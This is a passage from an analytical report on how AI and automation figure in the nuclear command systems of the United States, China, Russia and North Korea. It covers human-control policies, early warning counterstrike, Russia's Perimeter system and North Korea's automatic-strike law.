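
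The communications entry in the table comes from Saalman, who lists diagnostics for equipment including the terminals that carry orders to bomber crews. She describes her American examples as areas where AI may have been, or is being, integrated, so not all of them are evidence of a working system. Diagnostic software predicts which part will fail next. A false alarm would waste some of a technician's time, while a missed fault could remove one of the routes an order might take.

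Cybersecurity is the only nuclear use of AI that Scharre and Depp single out as making progress. Correll reported "tremendous strides" in protecting NC3 networks over the previous two years, partly because of funding from Congress, but did not say whether AI had contributed. Like checking sensors, protecting networks suits machine learning because networks supply plenty of data on normal behaviour.

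The main danger in cybersecurity is a tool that blocks suspicious traffic without human approval. Suppose an order can travel by three independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. All three would fail together once in 1,000 attempts. If the same security tool guarded all three routes and had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly cutting them off, the order would fail about 1.1 per cent of the time, eleven times as often. These numbers are invented, but any blocking tool shared between backup routes would have this effect to some degree. A tool that only alerted a technician would avoid it, but a real intruder would have longer to do damage.

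### Commercial models in the laboratories

Saalman lists both the Genesis Mission (a government AI programme) and the national laboratories' use of OpenAI's models under the management and security of the weapons stockpile. Some national laboratories do no weapons work, so this listing does not show that a commercial model has helped design a warhead.

The weapons laboratories' use of AI models is separate from command, because the laboratories do not detect attacks or send orders. They design warheads and use simulations and experiments, rather than full-scale nuclear tests, to judge whether the existing ones still work. A scientist who uses a language model to write simulation code has time to check it, as do colleagues.

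The laboratories' results reach nuclear planners because a warhead's reliability is part of the damage-expectancy formula. In the invented example from the first section, lowering the weapon's reliability from 0.9 to 0.8 would cut the damage expectancy from about 58 to 52 per cent, and planners might assign a second weapon to the target. An AI-assisted mistake in a laboratory could therefore affect a strike plan. But the government certifies the stockpile's safety and effectiveness every year, so people have far more opportunity to find the mistake than they would during an attack.

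### What the promise about "informing" covers

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Cotton repeated the promise in March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, and added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

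No later posture review had confirmed or withdrawn the promise by early 2026. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, report that Trump decided to skip the review, which each administration since 1994 had used to set out its nuclear policy. His administration's 2025 AI Action Plan does not discuss NC3. Saalman thinks the plan's preference for competitiveness over regulation may mean that policy is changing, and that the missing review makes this harder to judge.

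Because the promise covers *informing* as well as *deciding*, a person would have to act before the system sent the president a warning that an attack was under way. A promise that covered only the decision would be kept even if software classified the launch as an attack and showed the president a single response, as long as the president approved it.

The review's promise does not specify which steps are "critical", but the word must exclude some, because warning software discards thousands of sensor returns faster than anyone could approve them. An officer who glanced at a fused picture of the attack for a few seconds before approving it would also satisfy the wording.

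### What Congress has written

Congress has concentrated on the steps that follow the president's decision. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, it declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it named are the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision. None concerns the warning or advice that the president receives before deciding.

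The act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, seems to have added little on AI in nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* (2025) describes provisions on missiles, bombers and warheads but none on AI in command. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), most of the AI provisions are in a part of the act about cyberspace. The Institute for Law & AI highlights a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. These are all summaries, so they could omit a smaller nuclear provision. The act did make permanent a requirement to deploy at least 400 land-based missiles. Because those missiles limit how long the president has to decide, the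 requirement may increase demand for fast software more than any of the AI provisions.

Congress was considering a stricter rule in the summer of 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Liang was unsure whether the draft would pass.

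The next table applies these texts to five tasks, on a plain reading of their words.

| Task a machine might perform alone | 2022 review | 2025 act | Senate draft for 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge that an attack is under way | Needs a person, if "critical" | Not covered | Not covered |
| Choose targets for the president's options | Needs a person, if "critical" | Not covered | Not covered |
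| Decide to launch | Needs a person | Conflicts with the policy | Prohibited |
| Check that a launch order is genuine | Needs a person, if "critical" | Must not weaken the check | Not covered |
| Order a strike to stop | Needs a person | Not covered | Not covered |

The review covers the most tasks but is only a statement of policy, which a president can change without Congress. The Senate draft would bind the Pentagon by law but covers only the task that the military has shown the least interest in automating. A narrow ban has practical advantages, since officials can tell fairly easily whether a machine made the decision to launch. A ban on AI in targeting would first require agreement on whether AI includes the rule-based programs that already calculate damage expectancy. But the narrow ban would leave the software that ranks the president's options unregulated.

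### Human judgment and human control

The United States speaks of human control over nuclear use, which only the president can order. Its policy on conventional weapons uses a different standard. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that Liang notes has lacked a clear definition. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to send a weapon, which may then find and attack targets without a person approving each one.

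Saalman points out that the two standards may be hard to keep apart on platforms that carry both conventional and nuclear weapons. Suppose a bomber's crew uses the same route-planning or target-recognition software for both kinds of mission. The crew might spend years accepting its suggestions under the looser conventional standard. They would then bring the same habits to a nuclear mission they have only rehearsed, where the formal rules would require them to question those suggestions.

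The conventional standard is also changing. The Senate draft would require autonomous systems to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record how they selected targets. On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. In January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

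Hegseth's order makes the wording of nuclear law more important, because a supplier's own terms could no longer keep a model out of nuclear work that the law permits. If the Senate's ban took effect, a supplier could cite it to refuse to let its model decide on a launch, but not to refuse work on nuclear targeting.

### Priority and presence

Scharre and Depp write that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" for now, because the Pentagon is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative writes in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Scharre and Depp describe the Pentagon's priorities, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative covers all nuclear-armed states and counts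 intelligence analysis, cyber operations and the wider information environment as part of the nuclear enterprise.

Within the American nuclear command system, the public evidence favours Scharre and Depp. The most direct uses reported are cybersecurity and equipment diagnostics, and neither gives the president advice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's case is stronger for the surrounding systems. The organisation cites the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where armed forces already use AI for many of the tasks that also support nuclear decisions. The wars are not evidence that such tools have entered a nuclear command post. But the United States is connecting its nuclear and conventional networks and wants to integrate its plans, so tools adopted only for conventional forces could still affect what nuclear commanders see.

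A low priority may therefore be less reassuring than it seems, because Pentagon officials who treat AI as a matter for conventional forces may not check where its results go. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct regular, independent "fail-safe" reviews of how its weapons might be used by accident or without authority, and to include AI in them. It warns that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that AI undermines, such as the assumption that engineers can test a system adequately before using it. An American review could start by tracing each piece of information that would reach the president in the first ten minutes of an attack and recording which software had altered it. Officials would then have to say which of those alterations are "critical to informing" the decision.

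## What is China building, and how automated might it become?

China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and is on course for more than 1,000 by 2030, according to Pentagon estimates reported in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). The United States has about 3,700 and Russia about 4,300. As recently as 2019, China could detect a nuclear attack only with ground radars on its own territory, according to Cunningham's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (2019). It is now adding warning satellites and loading missiles into new silos. Its engineers therefore face design choices that American and Soviet engineers made decades ago, but they can use machine learning.

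Chinese officials publish principles but few details. In a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the State Council Information Office argues that transparency about "intentions and policies" is the most useful kind. Much of the public information about Chinese equipment therefore comes from foreign scholars and from the Pentagon, whose need to justify its budgets may bias its reports.

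### From Beijing to the launch crews

The white paper describes nuclear command as "highly centralized" and says units act only on the orders of the Central Military Commission (CMC), China's top military body. The Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, has both conventional and nuclear weapons. Saalman cites a 2024 study by Wood, Stone and Corbett for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, which found that conventional and nuclear orders probably take different routes. In a conventional war, the Rocket Force would work within a joint command alongside the other services, while an order for nuclear use would most likely go straight from the CMC to the launch units.

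In 2019, Cunningham described an automated Chinese command network that lets top leaders skip levels in the chain of command, several backup links to the mobile launchers, and technical controls that probably prevent crews from firing without permission. The network is automated in the sense that machines relay orders, not that they decide on them.

Warning data may take a less direct route. According to the 2024 study, joint command posts in China's regional theatres would collect and analyse data from the country's sensors. If so, theatre officers could influence what leaders believe about an attack but might never see the resulting order, in which case they could not object if it rested on a misreading of their data.

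The white paper does not explain how the CMC would reach a decision, whether its chairman, Xi Jinping, could decide alone, or who would give the order if he were dead. Consulting a committee takes longer than reaching one person, and a state with an unclear succession has a reason to want a way to retaliate without its leader.

### The evidence for early warning counterstrike

Cunningham found that China had designed its command system to retaliate after a nuclear strike. The Pentagon believes China now also wants the option of "early warning counterstrike", which the Pentagon compares to launch on warning. It judged that China "probably made progress on its attempts to achieve" this capability in 2024 and would keep refining it for the rest of the decade, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

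The Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress describes China's sensors, missiles and training. China launched two more infrared warning satellites from the Tongxun Jishu Shiyan series in 2024 and early 2025, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report*. The Pentagon estimates that the satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes (The Washington Times, 2025). China has also probably loaded more than 100 silos with DF-31-class solid-fuel missiles, which need no fuelling before launch. In December 2024 its forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, according to a summary of the report by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank.

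These findings all come from one Pentagon report, so the many news stories about them are not independent confirmation. Each finding has another possible explanation. Leaders can also use satellite warning to take shelter or send mobile launchers out of their bases. A force that had survived a first strike would also want to fire its remaining missiles quickly, before a second. The December launches tested crews in a planned exercise and do not show that China has practised the whole sequence from satellite warning to leader's order to silo launch. Together, though, fast warning, loaded silos and rapid firing suit early warning counterstrike better than a plan to retaliate only after being hit.

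It is also unclear whether China keeps its warheads on its missiles, and a missile in a silo cannot launch within minutes if its warhead is in a storage depot. In 2024 the Pentagon described China's warheads as "operational", which suggests that they are comparable to deployed American and Russian warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), an independent estimate, rejects that comparison.

Chinese texts offer less evidence. The white paper lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is improving. According to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*, this wording touches on the American claim but "falls short of confirming" it. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military text, contains few concrete details about nuclear command, according to Saalman. When journalists asked about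 the silos, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian did not address the details and accused the United States of seeking a pretext to upgrade its arsenal, The Edge Singapore reported.

If the Pentagon's times are right, Chinese satellites could raise an alert about as early as the American warning teams in Blair's timeline, who report by minute 4. China publishes no times for the later steps, so this estimate uses Blair's figures of five minutes to send and authenticate an order and up to five more to fire the missiles. If an incoming missile took 30 minutes to arrive, Chinese leaders would have about 16 minutes to assess the warning, confer and decide. They would have about one minute if a submarine fired the missile from close enough to arrive in 15.

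### Can a state with a no-first-use pledge fire before impact?

China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and its May 2025 white paper on national security and November 2025 white paper both repeat the pledge. Launching on warning is arguably compatible with the pledge, because an opponent whose nuclear missiles are in the air has already used them. The November paper describes China's defence policy as "striking only after being attacked", and a government could count a missile in flight as an attack.

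That defence of early warning counterstrike works only if the warning is correct. In 1983, sunlight on clouds caused the Soviet Union's new warning satellites to report a missile attack. If China fired in response to a similar false alarm, it would be the first to use nuclear weapons, even if its leaders had meant only to retaliate.

A second difficulty is that, even when the missiles are real, satellites and radars cannot detect whether their warheads are nuclear. An intercontinental missile used to be almost certain to carry a nuclear warhead. But Erickson (2025), a specialist on the Chinese military, lists among the Pentagon's new findings that China itself has fielded a conventional one, a version of the DF-27. If an opponent attacked Chinese silos with conventional missiles, China would break its no-first-use pledge by launching nuclear missiles before the attack landed. Waiting for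 the first explosion would show whether the attack was real and whether it was nuclear, but by then China might have lost most of the silos.

To be sure of keeping the pledge, officers would therefore have to use the warning system to judge what the missiles carry as well as whether they are real. They would probably judge the payload from the type of missile, the launch site and the number fired. Software could estimate it in seconds, but the estimate would be as hard to check as an estimate of intent.

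Early warning counterstrike also conflicts with tight central control. To launch within minutes, crews would need armed missiles beforehand, even if leaders withheld the codes until the last moment. That is hard to reconcile with the very late delegation that Narang expected of China. China could reduce this tension by arming the missiles in only some of its silos, or by arming them only in a crisis. Nothing published shows which it has chosen.

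### Chinese hopes and fears about AI

The Chinese experts Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued in a 2018 report for Tsinghua University, which Saalman summarises, that AI could reduce the danger of nuclear war but could also increase it. Rival nuclear states distrust one another and have to guess at each other's intentions, so better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information. If a satellite shows that an opponent's bombers are still parked, for example, a leader has less reason to fear an attack. Chen and Zhu also thought AI could help inspectors verify disarmament, and that states could offset some of its dangers in familiar ways, such as strengthening their silos.

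Their main fear was that the United States would use AI to track mobile missile launchers, which both China and Russia rely on for retaliation. They argued that tracking could be destabilising even if it didn't find every launcher, because it would only need to make retaliation less credible. The threatened state might then fire early, build more dangerous weapons or deploy unsafe AI. They thought it could instead attack the opponent's sensors, or use deception or adversarial networks, a machine-learning technique that could presumably help to fool image-recognition software. But they recognised that these measures could also lead to miscalculation, and that leaders might end up choosing between attacking too early and losing the war.

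The arguments conflict because a satellite that can reassure a state about an adversary's bombers can also find that adversary's launchers. China has launchers that such satellites could find, and it now has many surveillance satellites of its own. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) reports that China had more than 359 intelligence and surveillance satellites in January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018, and is investing in automated detection and tracking from low orbit.

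The fear of tracking could also help explain why China wants the option of firing its silo missiles on warning. In an invented example, China has 100 silo missiles, of which 10 per cent would survive an attack, and 100 mobile ones, of which 80 per cent would. If it waited until after the attack, it could retaliate with 90 missiles. Firing every silo missile on warning would double that to 180. If better tracking cut the survival of mobile missiles to 30 per cent, waiting would leave China with only 40 missiles, and firing the silo missiles on warning would raise the total to 130, more than three times as many. American progress in tracking could therefore push China towards faster launch procedures.

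Other Chinese writers have discussed AI inside the nuclear command system. In 2022 Zhang Dongdong, of Dalian Maritime University, argued that AI could make warning more reliable and improve command systems and even autonomous nuclear delivery platforms. In 2025 Lu Chuanying, a former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance, warned that the opacity of AI in facilities such as nuclear control systems complicates decisions and would make people doubt its output in an emergency. If leaders stopped to argue about whether to believe that output, AI could fail to save time even when it was right.

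Saalman notes that Chinese academics draw heavily on Western research, so some of these views may be responses to American debates. None of the writers she cites describes a system that China has deployed, but their work shows that Chinese specialists, including some at military institutions, are familiar with the problem of opacity.

### What the reported AI work would do

Saalman's survey covers dozens of Chinese platforms and contracts. The table lists examples, with an assessment of whether each could affect a decision to use nuclear weapons.

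| Function | Reported AI work | Evidence | Bearing on nuclear command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Predicting the course of hypersonic gliders, at the Air Force Early Warning Academy | Reported research | Close, since it would help show where an attack will land |
| Warning | Recognising targets and combining radar data, at the missile maker CASIC | Work since 2015 | Possible, but the methods also suit missile guidance |
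| Decision support | A machine-learning platform for modelling and decisions | Army contract | No published link |
| Decision support | Wargame simulators and tests with commercial language models | Experiments and products | Indirect, through planning and training |
| Targeting | Recognising objects in Jilin-1 and Taijing-4 satellite images | Reported in use | Indirect, through the choice of targets |
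| Cybersecurity | A platform that detects cyber threats | 2020 contract | Unknown, since it depends on which networks it protects |
| Delivery | Guidance for DF-26 missiles and hypersonic gliders | Mostly potential uses | None before the order |
| Delivery | Decision aids for H-6N and H-20 bombers | Possible use | Little before the order |
| Undersea | Uncrewed vehicles that could hunt submarines | In development | None directly, but they could threaten an opponent's retaliation |

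Only the two warning entries relate closely to the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both describe research. The cybersecurity contract is for a platform that gives "early warning" of hackers, not missiles. Saalman found no mention of submarine-launched missiles in China's discussions of AI. The longest lists cover guidance, drones and satellite images, where AI would change what China's forces can hit more than how its leaders decide to use those forces.

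Some entries are also weaker than they look. Saalman's summary lists precision guidance for the DF-26 among the functions China "has integrated", but in her chapter on weapons she says only that AI *would* improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. China reportedly achieved 95 per cent precision in identifying small objects in Jilin-1 images. Precision is usually the share of flagged objects that are real, so the figure does not show how many real objects the software misses.

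The language-model experiments may matter more in the long run. Researchers in the Strategic Support Force, which then handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, linked an experimental military AI to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human opponents. A team at a military university runs simulations to assist human decisions and feeds the results back into the software. If such simulations tended to reward escalation, as the rules of Payne's games did, commanders who trained with them could learn to favor escalation years before a crisis.

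The armed forces have also used the Chinese model DeepSeek for non-combat support. China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, has published AI research on materials and on simulating debris from high-speed collisions. This research, like the American laboratories' work, is separate from command.

### "Human primacy" and "relevant weapons systems"

The November white paper discusses nuclear command and military AI in separate chapters. The AI chapter states that "human primacy must be upheld", that people must bear "the ultimate responsibility", and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. That chapter does not mention nuclear weapons, and the passage on nuclear command, which promises strict obedience to the CMC, does not mention AI.

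The wording resembles a paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2021, which also called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. Saalman considers the 2025 text a return to this broader wording after Xi endorsed human control over nuclear use specifically in a 2024 statement with President Biden. The change need not be a retreat, since a chapter on military AI in general has to cover drones as well as missiles. Nuclear missiles may well be among the "relevant" systems, though the text does not make this clear.

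Even on the most generous reading, China's commitment covers only weapons. China could therefore automate the satellites that report an attack and the software that estimates whether incoming warheads are nuclear, and still keep every missile under human control. The American promise, at least in its wording, also covers actions critical to informing the president's decision, while the Chinese text has no equivalent.

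Requiring humans to hold "ultimate responsibility" is also weaker than requiring them to make the decision, because a leader who approved a machine's recommendation without time to examine it would still be responsible for the result. The stated purpose of human control is to prevent unauthorised actions, which addresses the "never" half of the always-never dilemma. Such control would stop a missile from being fired without an order but would not prevent leaders from giving a mistaken one.

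### Two predictions

One reason to expect extensive automation is that China's system is new. China is adding its warning satellites now, so it can design software and sensors together instead of connecting new programs to analogue equipment from the 1960s, as the Pentagon must. Its military also wants to prepare for "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese term for war in which AI is central to how forces sense, decide and fight. The white paper denies that China is in an AI arms race but says that China "advances its military intelligence", which here seems to mean AI rather than espionage.

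Central organisation may also help. In April 2024 China dissolved the Strategic Support Force and placed its space, cyber and network forces directly under the Central Military Commission. The commission can therefore give orders to both network operators and launch units, whereas the United States spreads these responsibilities across several commands. Early warning counterstrike would add pressure to automate, because staff cannot compare sensor data by hand in one minute.

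The opposing prediction is based on the Party's insistence on control. Cunningham ranks strict control by top leaders as the Chinese system's first aim, ahead of surviving an attack. Leaders who withhold launch authority from their own generals seem unlikely to give it to a program, particularly when Chinese specialists warn that such programs are opaque.

Distrust of the generals could push China's leaders toward automation or away from it. The Pentagon reports that corruption investigations have reduced their confidence in the military leadership. The Rocket Force's commander, chief of staff and political commissar all lost their posts after investigators began examining them in 2023. In March 2024 He Weidong, a vice chairman of the CMC, complained of false reports to the commission, and a year later the authorities reportedly detained him. Leaders might well prefer data straight from the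 sensors to their officers' reports. But corruption also affects equipment. The Pentagon links it to faulty lids on missile silos, and defects in software from a dishonest supplier could be much harder to detect.

The two predictions are compatible if they concern different functions. The Party wants control, so it has reason not to let a machine choose or launch a strike. But machines that bring data to Beijing and carry orders from it would increase the leaders' control by making them less dependent on the people in between. The network that lets leaders skip levels of command already does this. China is therefore likely to automate sensing, data fusion and the transmission of orders heavily, while keeping the formal decision with the CMC.

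That arrangement would satisfy the white paper, but it would remove many of the people who might notice a mistake. In a slow crisis, the leaders could summon experts and ask why the software had classed a launch as nuclear. If China relied on early warning counterstrike and a missile was 15 minutes away, the leaders would have about a minute to accept the classification or lose the chance to launch from the threatened silos before they were hit.

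## How far have Russia and North Korea provided for retaliation without their leaders?

An attacker facing a highly centralised nuclear command might try to kill its leaders before they can order retaliation, which specialists call decapitation. The weapons could survive but be useless, because nobody left alive would have the authority or the codes to fire them. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation, and Russia has kept it. North Korea has a law under which a nuclear strike would follow "automatically" if an enemy attacked its command system. The best public evidence suggests that Perimeter could not start a nuclear war by itself, and there is very little evidence that North Korea has a machine that could, although press reports often claim that both countries have one.

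### How a Russian launch order works

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter from about 2001, is one of the fullest public accounts of the Russian system. According to its notes, there is "almost no information" about Russian command and control. The chapter draws mainly on Blair's research from the 1990s, so some details may be out of date.

Russia's president decides whether to launch as supreme commander, on the advice of the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. A communications system called Kazbek connects the three. In a surprise attack, an alert from the warning satellites would activate Kazbek. The president would then issue a "preliminary command", which readies every link of the command network to carry a launch order. Once radars had confirmed the satellites' detection, the warning system would send a formal "missile attack" signal.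 The president could release the launch order and the codes only after that signal. The General Staff's central command post would then pass them to the missiles, submarines and bombers.

If Russia decided to strike first, no incoming attack would trigger the signal, so staff at the central command post would have to generate it by hand, on the orders of both the president and the defence minister. The military leadership could therefore stop a president from ordering a first strike alone, a check that American presidents do not face.

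This lock does not prevent a launch on a false alarm, because a false signal also opens it. Officers at two command posts would normally confirm a satellite warning before it went further. But if there were more than a certain number of indications of attack, the system might send the warning to the leadership automatically. Officers would still assess it, but their superiors would already be looking at it. A large false alarm could therefore reach the leadership faster than the five-missile alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983.

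Russia keeps the option of launching on warning, before the attacker's warheads land, so its leaders would have only a few minutes to decide in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union began a large programme in the 1970s to make such a launch possible, and the chapter describes retaliation, including launch on warning, as the main option in both Soviet and Russian planning.

### Four satellites and eleven radar stations

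Russia launched the first satellite of its current warning system in 2015 and had launched six by 2026. *Early warning*, a page from the independent research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, lists four of them as possibly working in January 2026. Four satellites are probably enough to watch all likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take the full set of ten.

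With so few satellites, Russia has to rely more on its radars. The research project lists eleven stations with working radars, ten in Russia and one in Belarus. The warning system can send its "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, but according to the chapter, it would probably track the missiles for longer first and apply stricter criteria. Radars detect a missile later than satellites do, so a gap in satellite coverage would leave the president with less time even if the radars worked perfectly.

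In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck one of the radar stations, at Armavir in southern Russia, and satellite photographs showed damage. Another drone reportedly targeted the station at Orsk a few days later. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces lists both stations as operational in 2026, so the damage may have been slight, or Russia may have repaired it.

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but the Russian radars it attacked in 2024 are also used to detect American missiles. Russia's 1993 military doctrine warned that deliberate attacks on its warning system could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one, and the chapter reads the doctrine as allowing a first strike in response. Russia did not respond to Ukraine's attacks that way. In a war with the United States, though, Russian officers would have much more reason to see a damaged radar as preparation for a nuclear attack.

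### Perimeter, step by step

In August 1974 the Soviet government ordered the Yuzhnoye design bureau to develop a missile that would carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead, according to the website Missilery.info. The aim was to get a launch order to the nuclear forces if an attack had destroyed every other link. The chapter describes how Russia could use these command rockets after losing its leaders:

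1. During a crisis, the president authorises a central or reserve command centre to retaliate if contact is lost. This would probably happen at the same time as the preliminary command.
2. Equipment at the centre checks whether it can still communicate with the president.
3. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Russian territory, such as seismic shocks.
4. If contact has been lost and the sensors have recorded explosions, officers at the centre can order a launch with their own codes.
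5. The command rockets take off and broadcast the order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, gives a similar account. It also mentions sensors for radiation and air pressure, and describes the last person in the chain as a fairly junior official in a protected bunker. It treats the sensors as part of Perimeter, while the chapter treats Perimeter mainly as a backup radio link. In both accounts, a person decides whether to fire.

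The process is much more automated after that decision. Missiles in silos could launch on the rockets' signal without their own crews doing anything, so a handful of people in one bunker would replace the many who normally have to authenticate an order and turn keys.

Requiring both lost contact and explosions makes a mistake much less likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that on any day of a large conventional war there is a 1 in 10 chance that bombing cuts the link to the president, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the sensors mistake something else for a nuclear explosion. A rule based on lost contact alone would go wrong on 1 day in 10. A rule requiring both would go wrong on 1 day in 100,000 if the two events were independent. In practice they are not, because a heavy conventional bomb on a command bunker could cut the line and shake the ground at the same moment.

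### Where the "Dead Hand" story comes from

The Soviet Union did plan a fully automatic mode. Once the leader had activated Perimeter, a timer would have run, and the command rockets would have launched unless someone sent an order to stop them. Planners rejected the idea because they feared the order to stop might not get through. According to the chapter, the Soviet Union "by all indications" never deployed Perimeter in that form.

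Press reports continued to describe Perimeter as automatic. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* quotes a 1993 *New York Times* story that describes the system sending signals to the rockets once it is switched on, without mentioning a person. The War Zone compares Perimeter to ERCS, an American system of command rockets, and notes that experts long described Perimeter as entirely automatic and that the question is still disputed. The Moscow Times (2020) still wrote that Perimeter would "automatically trigger" missile launches. Nobody can rule out that Russia has changed the system, since no outsider has inspected it, but the public evidence for an automatic mode consists of an abandoned plan and repeated press claims.

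Perimeter may also have been meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which two sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, say that this was the designers' aim. A leader who is sure that the country can retaliate after his death has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. In Zheleznyakov's words, the point was to "cool down all these hotheads". This fits the fact that the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, because a secret system can reassure the leaders who know about it but cannot deter an enemy.

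Perimeter offers only limited reassurance, because it can transmit a launch order but cannot protect the missiles meant to receive it. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Russian missile forces, said that if the United States put missiles in Europe, Russia would have to give up its doctrine of retaliation and adopt pre-emptive strikes. According to the same news report, translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, Russia had modernised Perimeter, so Yesin evidently did not think that was enough. In 2020 President Putin announced a hardened new command post and said that Russia would keep upgrading its command systems.

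### AI in Russian nuclear command

Russian officials have said little in public about AI in nuclear command. Saltini found that the government links progress in AI to Russia's sovereignty and standing in the world. All five of the states she studied stress human oversight, but it is unclear whether they mean the same thing by it. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, the radar and command centre of Moscow's missile defences are getting new software. The radar also contributes to early warning. Nothing published shows whether the software uses machine learning.

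In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), the Russian specialist Ryabikhin argues that distrust, technical failures and the lack of contact between the Russian and American armed forces raise the risk of accidental conflict. AI might reduce technical failures, but it would do nothing about the lack of contact.

The Soviet Union used a decision-support program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. The program did not control any weapons, but officials mostly gave it data that confirmed their fears. Schwartz and Horowitz report that its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. A modern version that summarised intelligence for the president would be much easier to add to Russia's system than a machine that fired missiles, and outsiders would be much less likely to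 notice it.

### What North Korea has written down

North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear policy requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system. According to the state news agency's English text, the strike would follow an operational plan decided in advance.

North Korea also revised its constitution in March 2026. Article 89 now gives command of the nuclear forces to Kim Jong Un, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, and allows him to delegate their use to a nuclear command body. The 2023 version only gave him command of all the armed forces, according to the Institute for the Study of War's comparison of the two texts. South Korea disclosed the changes in May, and North Korea published the full text in November, as Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*.

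The "automatic" clause is in North Korea's law, while the constitution says only that Kim *may* delegate. Many news stories have confused the two documents. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?*, for example, reports that the constitution orders an automatic strike if a foreign attack kills Kim. Bulin's *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* makes a similar claim in its headline, but the article quotes the two texts separately.

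The two provisions could conflict. If Kim died without delegating his authority, the law would require a strike that nobody had the constitutional power to order. Officers presumably have secret instructions for this case, which would matter more than either public text.

Bulin links the revision to the American seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and the Israeli attack that killed Iran's supreme leader and about 40 senior officials in February. Andrei Lankov, a Korea specialist quoted by IBTimes UK, said that North Korea's leaders "must now be terrified". These events may explain the revision's timing, but the fear is older, since the law came four years earlier.

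### Does "automatic" mean a machine?

The word could describe either a computer that detects an attack on the command system and sends the launch order, or standing orders that require officers to fire without waiting for further instructions. North Korea has not said which it means, but most of the public evidence suggests standing orders.

North Korea's law assigns nuclear command duties to a group of people. Bulin reports that Kim appoints the members of this command body and that they help him make nuclear decisions and carry them out. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, describes exercises in which North Korean units simulate nuclear strikes on South Korean bases and ports, and he thinks they show skill in authenticating orders. A force that relied on a machine would have less need to practise authentication. Most North Korean missiles are also on mobile launchers, which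 a crew has to drive into position and raise, so a launcher hidden in a tunnel could not fire on a radio signal alone, as a Soviet silo missile could.

North Korea would also struggle to build a reliable trigger. It has no known missile-warning satellites, and its radars serve mainly to detect aircraft. Even a good warning system would gain it little time. A missile would take about five and a half minutes to travel the 200 km between Seoul and Pyongyang, by the approximation that Mian and colleagues used for South Asia. A trigger based only on lost contact would cause far more false alarms.

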